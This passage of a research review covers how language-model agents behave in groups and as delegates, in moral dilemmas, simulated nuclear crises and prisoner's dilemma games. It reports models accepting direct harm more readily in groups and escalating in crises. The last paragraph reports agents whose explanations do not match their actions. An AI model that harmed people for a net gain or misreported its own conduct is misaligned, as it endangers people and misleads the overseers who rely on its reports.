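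Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, isolated the effect of discussion more cleanly. They asked six language models about moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups found it more acceptable to directly harm one person to help several others. This differs from favouring one's own side, and some models became more willing to benefit strangers over people they knew. But the result suggests that discussion among copies can weaken a rule against harming people, so consulting several copies doesn't guarantee a more cautious answer.

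Single models can also be aggressive. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one. One interpretation is that the deadline acted like a known last round and gave it less reason to hold back. The experiment did not compare single models with groups, and each percentage comes from only a handful of games.

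Experiments with people are a risky basis for predicting what AI delegates will do. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of twelve language models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Each either cooperated far more often than people do or never cooperated. A model that never cooperates alone can't become more competitive in a group, so some models may show no discontinuity effect for a reason unrelated to groups.

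A committee's instructions may matter more than whether it uses one AI delegate or several. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the simplest instructions, the strategies GPT-4o wrote to be aggressive cooperated with each other 30% of the time, and its neutral ones did so 99% of the time. The neutral strategies behaved much like those it wrote to be cooperative. Human representatives without instructions, by contrast, leaned towards competing. Delegating to such a model might therefore remove some toughness that nobody had asked for, but a committee could still request it.

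Competition between users could undo this advantage. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated people who copied whichever AI assistants earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did badly. This is partly because of the payoffs. In one of the games, a player who contributed 1 unit got back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. As in the race models, this outcome can arise without hostility between groups if users imitate success.

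Committees may also struggle to learn why a delegate acted as it did. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that, in an experiment on risky decisions, paired agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. The agents' reports about responsibility had little connection with how they had compromised. A committee would therefore learn more from a record of each move its delegate made in response to the other side than from the delegate's own explanation.
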